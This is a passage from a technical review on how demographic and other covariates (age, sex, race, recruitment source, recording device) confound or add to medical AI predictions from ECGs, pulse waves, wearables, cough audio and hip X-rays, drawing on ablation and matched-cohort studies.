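Adding the wearable summaries to demographics made the kidney function estimate worse. Without the demographics-only arm, the study would have shown only that adding demographics to the wearable summaries raised R² from 0.012 to 0.180, and readers might have concluded that the two inputs work well together. Inputs that carry little information can make estimates worse because the model fits chance patterns in them that do not recur in new people. For insulin resistance, the results varied so much between the five test groups that the drop may be due to chance.

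The demographics-only result for kidney function also looks better than it should, because laboratories calculate the filtration rate in this test from a blood sample with a formula that includes the patient's age. A model that receives age therefore already has one of the formula's inputs.

How useful the watch data appeared depended heavily on how the researchers processed it. Esmaeilpour and colleagues also turned the recordings into features using a wearable foundation model, a network trained in advance on large amounts of unlabelled sensor data. In a slightly different group of 923 people, these features alone explained 18.5% of the variation in kidney function (R² = 0.185), and adding them to demographics raised the R² from 0.227 to 0.283. A weak result from the signal alone may therefore just mean that the researchers extracted the wrong features.

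In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SensorFM on unlabelled recordings from five million people, then tested its features on 13,985 others. The 35 targets included heart disease, sleep disorders and mental health. SensorFM beat a demographics-only model on 24 of 30 targets. Adding demographics to SensorFM improved the result on 22 of 30, though usually modestly.

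These counts show how often an input helped, but not how much. Demographics predicted well when the researchers had few labelled examples, but SensorFM became the better predictor as the number grew. Demographics also added less to the largest version of SensorFM than to smaller ones on nearly all targets, probably because the largest version had learned to infer the same traits from the sensor data.

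For some targets, including insulin resistance and diagnosed heart disease, only the largest versions of SensorFM beat demographics alone. A few of these comparisons were almost circular. The formula for the Framingham score, which estimates the risk of heart disease, includes age and sex, for example, so a model that estimates the score from them is partly repeating the formula.

### Smoking and physical activity

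It is harder to say how much lifestyle adds, because most of these studies either left it out or mixed it with other inputs. Smoking was one of the 16 clinical items in the tuberculosis studies, but the researchers did not test a model without it. Huddart and colleagues' question covered only smoking or vaping in the last seven days, so a man who quit a month ago after 40 years of smoking would count as a non-smoker. Testing a model without smoking would have measured only the value of that answer, which people may not give accurately. None of these models received alcohol intake as a separate input.

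Data on physical activity are better because a watch can count steps. Esmaeilpour and colleagues found that people who walked more tended to have less insulin resistance. The correlation was −0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. It was −0.25 after adjusting for age and gender, so the link is not just due to younger people walking more. The correlation between steps and the cholesterol ratio weakened from −0.17 to −0.11 after the same adjustment.

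Yet the wearable summaries, which included step counts, did not improve the estimate of insulin resistance once the model had age, gender and body mass index. Body mass index correlated more strongly with insulin resistance (0.44) than any other demographic input did. If heavier people also walk less, body mass index already provides much of the information in step counts. The adjustment for age and gender would not have revealed this overlap.

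An ablation for smoking would face the same problem. In many countries men smoke more than women, and smoking varies with age. If researchers added smoking to a signal-only model, the model could use it partly as a proxy for sex and age, and their effect would be attributed to smoking. A fairer test would add smoking to a model that already has the signal, age and sex. If the AUROC then rises on new patients, smoking adds information that the other inputs lack. The same applies to alcohol and exercise.

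### When covariates add a lot

Much of the variation between studies comes from how accurate the signal is on its own. If a set of covariates has an AUROC of 0.70 alone and is unrelated to the signal among patients with the same diagnosis, then by the formula, adding it would raise a signal-only AUROC from 0.60 to 0.72, from 0.80 to 0.84, or from 0.95 to just under 0.96. The covariates are equally informative in all three cases, but a more accurate signal leaves fewer wrongly ordered pairs of patients for them to correct.

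The cough is a weak signal, and adding the clinical items raised AUROC by about 0.11. The ECG is a stronger signal for many heart conditions, which is consistent with the small gains from adding age and sex when predicting the Alberta diagnoses.

Blood clots in the lung, the one diagnosis for which accuracy did not improve, do not fit this explanation. A clot often leaves little trace on an ECG, so there should have been plenty of room for improvement. Age and sex probably did not help because they do little to separate patients with clots from other hospital patients, many of whom are also old.

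Age predicts best when the target varies with age, as kidney function and the risk of death within five years do. A high AUROC for the combined model is then weak evidence that the signal is useful, so the covariates-only arm matters most.

A covariate can also help by supplying information that the recording missed. Atrial fibrillation may come and go, so a ten-second ECG can easily miss it, but a past diagnosis shows that the patient has had it. This may be one reason why the network for tricuspid regurgitation, the leaking heart valve, performed best when it also received past diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure. A model can partly infer age from the ECG, however, so adding age as a number may improve accuracy less than the demographics-only baseline suggests.

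### Whether the gain holds elsewhere

Nearly all these gains were measured on patients who resemble the training patients. Huddart and colleagues split the tuberculosis data at random by person, so patients from all seven countries were in both the training and test sets. If people with a certain weight or history happened to have tuberculosis more often at one clinic, a model could learn that association in training and score better on the test because of it, even if the association held nowhere else.

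*External validation of cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026) later tested the eleven cough-only entries on 303 adults with coughs in Lima, Peru. Their AUROCs fell from 0.689–0.743 to 0.480–0.615, and the lowest was slightly worse than guessing. The entries did better among people aged 35 or over and among those with previous tuberculosis.

That result concerns the signal alone, and the combined models were not tested. The questionnaire might have lost less accuracy in Lima, since tuberculosis causes weight loss and fever everywhere. But how strongly these symptoms point to tuberculosis depends on how many of the other patients have infections that also cause them. The setting could matter even more than the country. Everyone in the dataset had been coughing for at least two weeks and had come to a clinic, and Huddart and colleagues warn that models built on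 it may do worse when screening people without symptoms.

Testing whether the clinical items add as much in a new place would require all three arms there. Researchers could do this with the existing data by training on six of the countries, testing on the seventh, and repeating this for each country.

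## How much does the signal already reveal about the patient?

An ablation that drops age from a model's inputs still leaves the model much of the same information if the network can estimate age from the ECG or pulse wave. Leaving out age, sex or race to stop a model from using it may therefore have very little effect.

### Age and sex

In *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, the network that best predicted sex reached an AUROC of 0.933 after the researchers fine-tuned it on patients' recorded sex. Before fine-tuning, it had only learned to predict how an ECG continues, from 10.7 million recordings. The researchers also tested this earlier version by keeping it fixed and training only a small output stage on its features, which gave an AUROC of 0.918. The network had therefore learned the differences between male and female ECGs without being given anyone's sex.

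The pulse wave contains information about age because arteries stiffen over the years, which changes the wave's shape. Three studies measured how precisely a model can recover age from it. Pal, Barney and Cannesson (2026), in *Physiological Waveform Features Based Aging Clocks Associate with Cardiovascular Disease*, took more than 840 measurements from each heartbeat of surgical patients. Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them*, used UK Biobank, a large British health study that stores a single averaged pulse per person. Brag (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction*, used ten-second recordings and a network that had never been trained on age.

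| Study | People | Average error (years) | Error when guessing the average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | 17,327 surgical patients, aged 18 to 90 | 5.90 | about 14 (implied by the spread of ages) |
| Karpurapu and colleagues | 170,624 volunteers, aged roughly 40 to 70 | 5.24 | 6.98 |
| Brag | 906 surgical patients, aged 18 to 92 | 9.28 | 11.91 |

The errors are hard to interpret without the last column. UK Biobank has the smallest error, but its participants are so close in age that guessing the average age for everyone is nearly as accurate. Compared with that guess, using the pulse wave cut the error by more than half in the largest surgical group and by about a quarter in the other two studies.

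Researchers at Apple reported much smaller errors, of about 2.4 to 3.2 years, from the Apple Watch. Karpurapu and colleagues doubt these figures, partly because nobody outside the company can check them on the same data. Their own study, *Vascular age estimation using a consumer wearable sleep tracker* (2026), found errors of 7.25 years with a smart ring and 6.28 years with a medical fingertip sensor in the same 160 healthy adults. It is not a strict replication, since one averaged pulse from a finger contains less information than months of recordings from a wrist. Even with an error of six or seven years, a model can tell most 70-year-olds from most 45-year-olds.

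Brag also found that the information about age is mostly in the shape of the wave. Seven measurements of heart rate and its variation predicted age with an error of 11.49 years, barely better than guessing. A model given only sex, height, weight, body mass index and blood pressure had an error of 10.04 years, so these fields still reveal something about a patient's age after age itself is deleted from the record.

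One of the models in the same comparison was trained to estimate age on data from 212,231 people in UK Biobank. On surgical patients aged 18 to 92, its estimates all fell between 38 and 67, with an average error of 11.50 years. A diagnostic network that relies on a hidden estimate of age could fail in the same way at a new hospital, even though the date of birth in the record would still be correct.

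### Recorded race

Mass General Brigham's *Research Spotlight* describes a network that distinguishes Black from White people by their ECGs. The hospital group's researchers started with an archive of about 10 million ECGs from 1.76 million people and excluded people with heart or brain disease. Their best model identified self-declared race correctly more than 86% of the time, with similar results in men and women. Unlike an AUROC, this percentage depends on the mix of people in the test. If 86% were White, answering "White" every time would do as well.

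The QRS complex contributed significantly to the classification, but its duration probably does not explain the result. In *Electrocardiographic Findings in Brazilian Adults without Heart Disease* (2017), the typical QRS lasted 92 milliseconds in White, brown and Black men, and other standard intervals differed by only a few milliseconds. If the same is true in Massachusetts, the network must use the shape or height of the QRS, or combine many small differences that no doctor would notice.

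The researchers suspect social and environmental causes. The patterns the network relied on looked similar in Black and White people at birth and diverged with age. That alone doesn't rule out genetics, since inherited traits such as baldness can take decades to appear. The network was also less accurate for people with low incomes, because it classified more of the White people among them as Black. This is better evidence for the researchers' view, since it suggests the network learned partly from something that accompanies poverty.

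Differences in age, sex and health between racial groups can also make race appear recoverable from the signal. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) examined this with echocardiogram videos. A network trained at Stanford and tested at a Los Angeles hospital identified sex with an AUROC of 0.85, but race with AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.71.

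The researchers then built training sets of equal size in which they varied how strongly race was correlated with sex or age. In a balanced set, half of the White patients and half of the others were men, while in the most imbalanced set for sex, all the White patients were men and all the others were women. Across these sets, the AUROC for telling White from non-White patients ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. At the most imbalanced extreme, it was about the same as the AUROC for detecting sex or age, because identifying race had become the same task. (The test patients presumably had the same imbalance, since detecting sex would not otherwise help to identify race.) Changing the racial mix hardly affected the detection of age or sex, and the AUROC for sex stayed between 0.81 and 0.83.

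The patients' other illnesses also gave some indication of race. A simple model given only each patient's list of diagnoses, with no video, separated White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.62. A network that could detect signs of those illnesses in the heart could therefore infer race to some extent without any feature specific to race.

An AUROC for race therefore depends on the patients tested as much as on the signal. The ECG study used a different recording and excluded people with heart disease, so the echocardiogram results do not refute it. The ECG study's accuracy was also similar in men and women, which is evidence against sex as the explanation. But remaining differences in age, blood pressure or other aspects of health could account for some of the 86%.

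The fact that race can be recovered from a signal does not show that a diagnostic model uses it. *A Review of Racial Differences and Disparities in ECG* (2025) lists a study of 97,829 patients in which racial variation in the ECG did not impair a network's detection of weak pumping. It also lists a heart failure study whose main model did significantly worse for Black patients aged 40 or under than for other patients of that age.

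### 1,243 diagnoses from one ECG

Hughes, Theurer and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram*, trained a network to detect 1,243 diagnoses from the ECG alone. They used 954,817 ECGs from 318,316 Stanford patients, and repeated the work with a separate network on 1.35 million ECGs from Cedars-Sinai. An ECG counted as positive for a diagnosis if its code appeared in the patient's record within 30 days of the ECG.

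At Stanford, the network did better than chance on 1,110 of the diagnoses. The researchers say this may not be surprising, since age, sex, race and many illnesses affect the ECG. They focused on 566 diagnoses that the networks could detect at both hospitals and that had at least 500 ECGs at each. Of these, 78 reached an AUROC above 0.80 at Stanford and above 0.75 at Cedars-Sinai. Many were heart conditions, but they also included respiratory failure (0.86 at Stanford), a shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells (0.83) and menstrual disorders (0.84).

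Hughes and colleagues compared the Stanford network with a linear model that received only age, sex, race or ethnicity, and body mass index. The linear model did better on 10.1% of the 566 diagnoses, or about 57. Many of these were disorders of one sex, diseases of old age, or cancers of the bladder, skin or breast. The network was usually poor at detecting these diagnoses, and scored above 0.75 on only four: dementia, a broken thigh bone, lupus and menstrual disorders.

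The network identified menstrual disorders with an AUROC of 0.84, but it could have done so by recognising the ECGs of younger women, so the result doesn't show that these disorders affect the heart's electrical activity. Patients with the diagnosis were on average 41 years old, compared with 62 for everyone else, and almost all were women. Age alone gave an AUROC of 0.82, and the full set of demographics gave 0.92. The network did worse than the full set because an ECG reveals age and sex imperfectly.

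Results with a single ECG lead fit this explanation, since one lead probably reveals less about the patient's sex than all 12 do. When the researchers gave a network only one lead, its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.71 for menstrual disorders and from 0.74 to 0.58 for prostate cancer, which occurs only in men.

For the other 90% of diagnoses, the network did better than the linear model, which is evidence that the ECG contains information beyond demographics. If the ECG revealed only age, sex, race and body mass index, the network could not beat a well-built model that received those facts directly. But the linear model can't easily learn that a disorder is common in middle-aged women and rare in both younger women and men, so a more flexible demographic model might have beaten the network more often.

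The comparison also doesn't show how much of the network's accuracy comes from inferred demographics, even where the network was more accurate. No model received both the ECG and the demographics, so the study can't show what either adds to the other. The extra information in the ECG may often reflect severe illness in general rather than a specific disease. Among 37 groups of non-cardiac conditions that the network detected well, its scores for four conditions could detect 35 almost as accurately as their own scores did. For example, the score for respiratory failure detected sepsis with an AUROC of 0.84, the same as the score for sepsis.

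Pulse waves did less well against a similar baseline. *AnyPPG* (Nie, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a network on 1,468 diagnoses in 15,759 hospital patients. The network beat the best model built from age, sex and race on 843 of them (57.4%). This doesn't mean that an ECG is that much more informative than a pulse wave, because Hughes and colleagues had already discarded the diagnoses their network couldn't detect, whereas Nie and colleagues included 118 on which theirs did no better than guessing. Nie and colleagues also tested their network in a single clinical cohort.

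Some of the pulse-wave network's striking results are for diseases of old age, such as dementia (0.81) and glaucoma (0.72). We can't tell what the pulse wave contributed without comparing these results with those from demographics alone for the same diseases.

### Matching patients on age and sex

Comparing patients of the same age and sex removes most of what a model could gain by inferring either. *ECG trained artificial intelligence for the detection of patients with inducible myocardial ischaemia* (Lim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for a shortage of blood to the heart muscle that appears under stress. The patients had been treated to restore blood flow through narrowed arteries, and the controls had CT scans showing no narrowing. The patients averaged 66 years old and the controls 55, and 71% of the patients were men, compared with 60% of the controls.

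The network read only the ECG and reached an AUROC of 0.90. If the ages in each group follow a bell curve, the published averages and spreads imply that age alone would reach about 0.78. The researchers also built a second model from 7,414 ECGs of patients and controls matched on age and sex, and it reached 0.85. The ECG therefore contains information beyond age and sex about ischaemia, or something closely associated with it.

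The two results agree well with the formula for combining independent inputs. A signal with an AUROC of 0.85 among people of the same age, combined with an age difference that gives 0.78 alone, should give about 0.90. But the size of the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much the first model relied on age and sex, because the matched dataset was little more than half the size of the original, and less training data could have lowered the AUROC by itself. Testing the original network on matched patients would have avoided this problem.

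The first model also gave more false alarms in older groups, which suggests that it used age. It correctly cleared 79.6% of the controls with clear CT scans (average age 55), 84.4% of people who had passed an exercise test (average age 50), and 92.2% of people aged 19 to 35. Undetected artery disease can't explain this order, because doctors had checked the oldest group's arteries by CT. Age, or something that comes with it, such as high blood pressure, is a more likely reason.

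Lim and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.94 for separating reference patients from the group aged 19 to 35. The reference patients included people about to have bypass surgery, whose average age was 66. Age alone would separate the two groups almost perfectly, so the 0.94 adds little evidence that the network detects ischaemia.

### Removing age from the inputs

Some researchers use a quicker test for shortcuts by removing age from the inputs and seeing whether accuracy falls. Truong, Hoang and Truong (2026), in *Detecting Neurovascular Instability from Multimodal Physiological Signals Using Wearable-Compatible Edge AI*, ran this test on data from 113 people, 45 of whom had disease of the brain's blood vessels. The patients were 69 years old on average, and the healthy people were 47. Age alone gave an AUROC of 0.872. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.927 with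 all its inputs and 0.923 without age. The researchers concluded that the model "does not rely on age as a shortcut feature".

An unchanged AUROC after age is removed doesn't show that the pulse wave contains information about disease beyond the patient's age, because removing an input measures only what the remaining inputs can't replace. Suppose a disease depends only on age, and the pulse wave reflects age perfectly and nothing else. A model that received both would score the same as a model that received only the pulse wave, although both would merely be estimating age.

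The groups in this dataset were 22 years apart in age, so a rough estimate of age would have separated them almost as well as exact age. If ages follow bell curves, an estimate as precise as the one Pal and colleagues obtained would give an AUROC of about 0.85, compared with 0.87 for exact age. Recordings of 2.1 seconds may not allow that precision, but the model's inputs still included blood pressure, body mass index, sex and heart rate. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, and systolic pressure was the most influential input.

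Truong and colleagues also note that their main model scored 0.923, compared with 0.872 for age alone. This is better evidence, because a model that only estimated age should not beat age alone. But the improvement could have come from blood pressure instead of the pulse wave. The 95% confidence interval for the main model, 0.869 to 0.968, also just includes the result for age alone.

The age-restricted analysis is more informative, since age can explain less when everyone is of a similar age. Among the 51 people aged 60 or over, the random forest scored 0.933 with age and 0.914 without it, which makes it less likely that the model only tells old people from young ones. However, restricting the age range does not match the two groups on age. The healthy people could mostly be in their early sixties and the patients in their seventies, and the study gives no age-only result for this group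 to show how much that matters.

The group also contains only 16 healthy people, so moving one of them from the lowest score to the highest would change the AUROC by about 0.06. The results for other age cut-offs suggest that chance had a large effect. The AUROC fell to 0.881 for people aged 50 or over and 0.856 for those aged 55 or over, as expected if age had been helping, but then rose to 0.933 for those aged 60 or over. Truong and colleagues plan to recruit age-matched participants in their next study.

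### When an older signal means older arteries

Even if a network detects only age, the age it infers from a signal may reflect the patient's health as well as their date of birth. Two people aged 60 can have arteries in very different condition, and if one has a pulse wave typical of a 68-year-old, the extra eight years may be a measure of arterial damage.

Several studies support this reply. Pal and colleagues found that patients whose pulse waves gave an age estimate at least six years above their real age had 1.87 times the odds of cardiovascular disease, compared with patients whose estimates were close to their real age, after adjusting for real age and sex. Patients whose estimates were more than six years too low had 0.68 times the odds. Among women aged 18 to 50, 49% of those with "older" pulse waves had cardiovascular disease, compared with 31.5% of all women in that age range.

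The adjustment for real age is essential because models of this kind tend to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people. Without it, a gap between estimated and real age could reflect only how old someone is. In Brag's data, the best model was wrong by an average of 5.6 years for patients in their fifties and 15.7 years for those aged 20 to 40.

ECGs give similar results. In *Association of lifestyle with deep learning predicted electrocardiographic age* (2023), the gap between ECG age and real age in a large British group was associated with existing cardiovascular disease and with all four lifestyle factors studied. An association with existing disease can't show whether the disease or the gap came first. Hempel, Ribeiro and colleagues addressed this in *Explainable AI associates ECG aging effects with increased cardiovascular risk* by using a German group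 followed for more than 20 years. They too linked the ECG's signs of ageing to higher cardiovascular risk.

In the Alberta study by Sun and colleagues, adding patients' recorded age and sex improved an ECG network's prediction of death within five years. This suggests that any signs of ageing the network found in the ECG did not fully replace those records.

An accurate age estimate is not necessarily useful. A network that always estimated age exactly would give every 60-year-old the same result, so it could not show whose arteries had aged faster. Only differences between the estimate and the real age can show that, and those differences also include ordinary errors. In *Sorting Science From Marketing in the Era of Data-Driven Biological Aging Clocks* (2026), Russell Bowler of the Cleveland Clinic cautions that such models do not measure a literal true age and usually capture a mixture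 of biology and behaviour.

An age-matched test set can separate the two uses of age. The model no longer gains from telling 60-year-olds from 30-year-olds, but it can still benefit if stiff arteries make one 60-year-old's pulse wave look older than another's. Part of the ischaemia model's 0.85 on matched data may therefore come from real ageing of the heart and vessels, which a doctor would want it to detect. Methods that remove all information about age from a signal would risk removing these signs of ageing too.

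## How does a covariate become a shortcut?

A covariate becomes a shortcut when its link with the disease differs between the training data and the setting where doctors use the model. The ischaemia model's patients, for example, were on average 11 years older than its controls. Gaps like this usually come from how researchers assemble their data, and how networks learn can make the effect worse.

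### Cases and controls from different places

Many diseases are rare enough that a random sample of the public would contain few cases, so researchers often recruit sick people from a hospital and healthy people from somewhere else. Suppose a team trains a model on 1,000 hospital patients with a disease, 80% of them old, and 1,000 people without it from a screening programme, 20% of them old. Doctors will use the model in a clinic where half the patients are old and the disease affects 10% of old patients and 5% of young patients.

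The training data contain 800 cases and 200 controls among older patients, for odds of 4, and 200 cases and 800 controls among younger patients, for odds of 0.25. The odds ratio for age is therefore 16. In the clinic, the odds are 0.111 for older patients and 0.053 for younger ones, a ratio of 2.1. Age is a real risk factor here, but recruitment inflated its odds ratio more than sevenfold.

A model that uses only age would have an AUROC of 0.80 in the training data. If we pair every case with every control, 64% of the pairs have an old case and a young control, which the model ranks correctly. In another 32%, both patients are the same age, so each pair counts as half. In the clinic, the model's AUROC would be 0.59.

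The team knows that half of the people in the training data are sick, compared with 7.5% in the clinic. They correct for this by lowering everyone's log-odds by the same amount until the average risk before the ECG is 7.5%. This leaves the odds ratio for age at 16, so the model puts a young patient's risk at about 1% instead of 5%, and an old patient's at about 14% instead of 10%.

Now suppose the ECG shows a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10. The calculation assumes that the finding is independent of age given disease status, so it is equally common in old and young people with the disease, and equally common in old and young people without it. The ratio is then 10 for everyone, in the training data and in the clinic.

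| | Young patient | Old patient |
|---|---|---|
| True risk before the ECG | 5% | 10% |
| Model's estimate before the ECG | 1% | 14% |
| True risk after the finding | 34% | 53% |
| Model's estimate after the finding | 9% | 62% |
| Estimate after the finding from a model without age | 45% | 45% |

If the clinic refers everyone with a risk above 10% for an ultrasound scan, the model would send this young patient home with a one in three chance of disease. Ignoring age altogether would give a more accurate estimate for both patients. (Another common correction multiplies everyone's odds by the odds of disease in the clinic divided by those in the training data. It puts the young patient at 2% before the finding and 17% after it, but the average risk before the ECG comes out at 13%, because the clinic has far more old people without the disease than the training data do.)

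The team would probably not notice the problem in its own tests. Suppose the ECG alone reaches an AUROC of 0.80, with scores that follow bell curves of equal width in sick and healthy people. Adding age would raise the AUROC to 0.90 on new people recruited in the same way, but lower it to 0.77 in the clinic. If the combined model gave age the correct weight, it would reach 0.81 in the clinic.

The independence assumption often fails because ECGs change with age, so a network could learn the same exaggerated link from the ECG even if the team removed age from the inputs.

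*DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A background factor is unrelated to a disease in the population, but a study enrols 90% of the people whose background matches their disease status and only 10% of the others. A rule that predicts the disease from the background alone is wrong for 10% of the people enrolled. If a second study reverses these enrolment rates, the same rule is wrong for 90%.

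The example also includes a body measurement that depends on both the disease and the background factor. A rule that subtracts the background factor from this measurement is wrong for only 2.3% of people in either study. The background factor is therefore useful for interpreting the measurement, even though it is misleading as a base rate. But in a real study, the network isn't given the exact formula linking the disease, the background factor and the measurement, so it has to learn both uses of the background factor from data in which they are mixed together.

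### Pooled datasets

Combining ECGs from several hospitals or studies provides more patients, but the disease is usually more common in some of these sources than in others. If a network can recognise the source of an ECG, it can use the source as a covariate even though the source was not provided as an input.

In 2026, Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff trained a network on 70,075 ECGs from four Danish cohorts and UK Biobank, and it identified the correct cohort for 93.4% of the ECGs. Its F1 score, which depends less on the sizes of the cohorts, was 77.1%. The researchers could not explain the result by the ECG device, the software, or the participants' age, sex or other illnesses.

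They then tested when this ability biases a model, using one outcome that is easy to detect from an ECG (sex) and one that is hard (diabetes). They found bias only when the outcome was hard to detect and more common in some cohorts than others. This makes sense, because extra information helps most when the signal is weak. If 20% of people in one cohort and 5% in another had diabetes, recognising the cohort would be as useful as a risk factor with an odds ratio of nearly 5.

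In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can harm performance at a new hospital. They pretrained a network on about five million ECGs from the United States, Brazil and China. The network saw the ECGs in small batches and learned to recognise which ones came from the same patient. When a batch mixed several sources, it could tell many patients apart just by recognising where their ECGs came from.

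The researchers next trained a classifier to identify sex from the network's features, using only patients from a Boston hospital, and tested it on the Brazilian ECGs. The AUROC was 0.598. When they repeated the pretraining with each batch drawn from a single source, the AUROC rose to 0.927, and the average error in estimating age fell from 24.0 years to 7.9.

The network trained on mixed batches had averaged 0.955 for sex in an earlier test, where each classifier was trained and tested on patients from the same source. This was better than any network pretrained on a single source. Khattak and colleagues think the network had mainly learned to recognise recording equipment, because a visual map of its features showed clusters that seemed to follow the type of device. Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues found no such link with devices in their own data, and a visual map is limited evidence, so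 the cause is still uncertain.

As with the tuberculosis recordings, splitting the pooled patients at random does not reveal this problem. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) found that ordinary cross-validation, which uses such splits, overestimates how well ECG classifiers will perform on a new source.

### Lung sounds from four devices

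Developers sometimes explicitly tell a model which device made a recording, hoping that it will learn to correct for differences in sound. Kontogiannis, Tzamalis and Nikoletseas (2026), in *Metadata-Conditioned Audio Transformers for Adaptive Respiratory Sound Classification*, did this with a public collection of lung sounds from 126 patients. The recordings contain 6,898 breaths, each labelled as normal or as containing crackles, wheezes or both. Their network received the sound, the device, the recording location on the chest, the patient's age and body mass index, and the length of the breath. They left out sex because it had no significant association with any type of sound.

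The recording device was strongly associated with the labels. One of the four devices recorded 63% of the breaths but accounted for over 80% of the crackle labels. Breaths with only crackles make up 27% of the collection, so at least 34% of that device's breaths must have had this label, compared with at most 15% for the other three devices combined. The recording location was also associated with the labels, as 71% of the recordings from the windpipe were normal.

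A network could use the recording device in two ways. It could adjust for how each microphone changes the sound, which would help with any patient. Or it could learn that breaths recorded on one device are more likely to crackle, which would fail at a clinic that uses the same device for everyone. These two effects are hard to separate in this data because 122 of the 126 patients were each recorded on only one device, so a difference between devices could equally be a difference between the patients recorded on them.

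Each network's score is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The network with sound alone scored 60.17. Adding the other inputs just before the final classifier raised this to 61.19, and feature-wise modulation throughout the network raised it to 62.37. The best version, which also learned which features each input should adjust, reached 64.11. All scores are averages of five training runs, and the best version's score varied by about 1.15 points between runs.

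The improvement is probably real for this collection, but it doesn't show which way the network used the device. The dominant device supplied over 80% of the crackle labels in both the training and test data, so either use would have improved the score. Kontogiannis and colleagues did not report a model with only the non-sound inputs, or one with every input except the device, and they leave testing on unseen devices to future work. The best network in their comparison scored 67.55 from sound alone, so the extra inputs aren't essential for a high score.

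### Selection into testing

A covariate can also become a shortcut because of who gets tested for a disease and who agrees to take part in a study. The clearest evidence comes from attempts to detect COVID-19 from people's voices and coughs. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that this might work, and 44 of them reported a performance above 0.90, according to Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*.

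Coppock and colleagues tested the idea for the UK government. They had laboratory test results from 67,842 adults, 23,514 of whom were infected, and recordings of each person coughing, breathing out sharply and speaking a sentence.

The participants came from two sources, which Budd, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19*, describe in detail. One was REACT-1, a survey that sent tests to a random sample of people in England. Few of them were infected, so the team also recruited from Test and Trace, the national testing service. Most people used that service because they had symptoms, and the team at first concentrated on inviting those who had tested positive. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, counted the participants from the first nine months:

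| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited through Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| Recruited through REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |
| Any symptoms | 12,753 | 5,548 |
| No symptoms | 446 | 18,271 |

These counts imply that recruitment source alone would predict infection with an AUROC of 0.97, and that the answer to a single yes-or-no question about symptoms would reach 0.87. The data included few people with an ordinary cold, because those who went to Test and Trace were less likely to be invited after testing negative, and few people in a random sample have a cold on any given day. A network could therefore do well by detecting that someone sounded ill, whatever the illness.

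Coppock and colleagues estimate that the correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among people recruited on the basis of symptoms, compared with 0.15 in a general population where 2% are infected. Infected participants also had a median age 12 years lower than uninfected participants, which Pigoli and colleagues suggest may reflect higher vaccination rates among older people or differences in behaviour.

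With a random split into training and test data, the best network reached an AUROC of 0.846, similar to the results in the earlier papers. The researchers then built a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with the same mix of recruitment source, age band, gender and six symptom variables (including cough, sore throat and shortness of breath) in each group. The AUROC fell to 0.619. Training the network on matched people as well raised it only to 0.635, although the matched training set was much smaller.

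Models that receive covariates directly have the same problem. Pigoli and colleagues trained a simple model on the participants' recorded details, without any audio. It scored 0.95 on a random split and 0.59 on matched people. The second score was bound to be low because matching removes most of the differences such a model could use. But the 0.95 didn't measure how well the model would work on the public either.

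The drop from 0.846 to 0.619 also overstates how much of the audio network's accuracy was spurious, because COVID-19 causes coughs and sore throats, and matching on symptoms removes this genuine evidence along with the effect of recruitment. Coppock and colleagues defend the matching by arguing that a questionnaire can collect symptoms more easily than a microphone can, so an audio test is useful only if it detects something else.

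They also tested the models on a group designed to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. The audio network scored 0.733, a model using symptoms and demographics scored 0.757, and a model using all three inputs scored 0.787. Adding audio to the questionnaire therefore improved the score slightly, despite the paper's title. When the researchers weighed infections prevented against needless isolation, the combined model was better than the questionnaire in some situations and worse in others.

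Even the 0.619 may not come entirely from COVID-19. In one exploratory test, the researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. The replacements should contain no trace of the virus, but a simpler audio model still separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.60 on the original recordings. Background noise or unreported symptoms could explain this, though the researchers do not consider the result conclusive.

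### Hip fractures and hospital scanners

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), an influential early study, found that matching on age and sex is not always enough to expose a shortcut. It used 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture, from 9,024 patients in New York. Each X-ray came with five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

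Their models predicted all 19 of these variables from the X-ray with better than chance accuracy. They identified the scanner almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and priority orders less accurately (AUROC 0.79). Hospitals send different patients to different departments and machines, so these details help predict who has a fracture.

A model that received only the X-ray detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. The researchers then tested it on sets of about 200 fracture images and 200 others, chosen to be alike in more and more ways:

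| Test set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No matching | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

When patients were matched on age and sex, the model still seemed to detect fractures. When they were matched on all the patient and hospital variables, it did no better than guessing. The researchers concluded that it had predicted fractures indirectly, through those variables.

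The model's design probably contributed to this. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs. They then summarised the network's output as ten numbers, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. These steps may have left little detail about a thin crack in a bone. The model also had only 572 fracture images to learn from.

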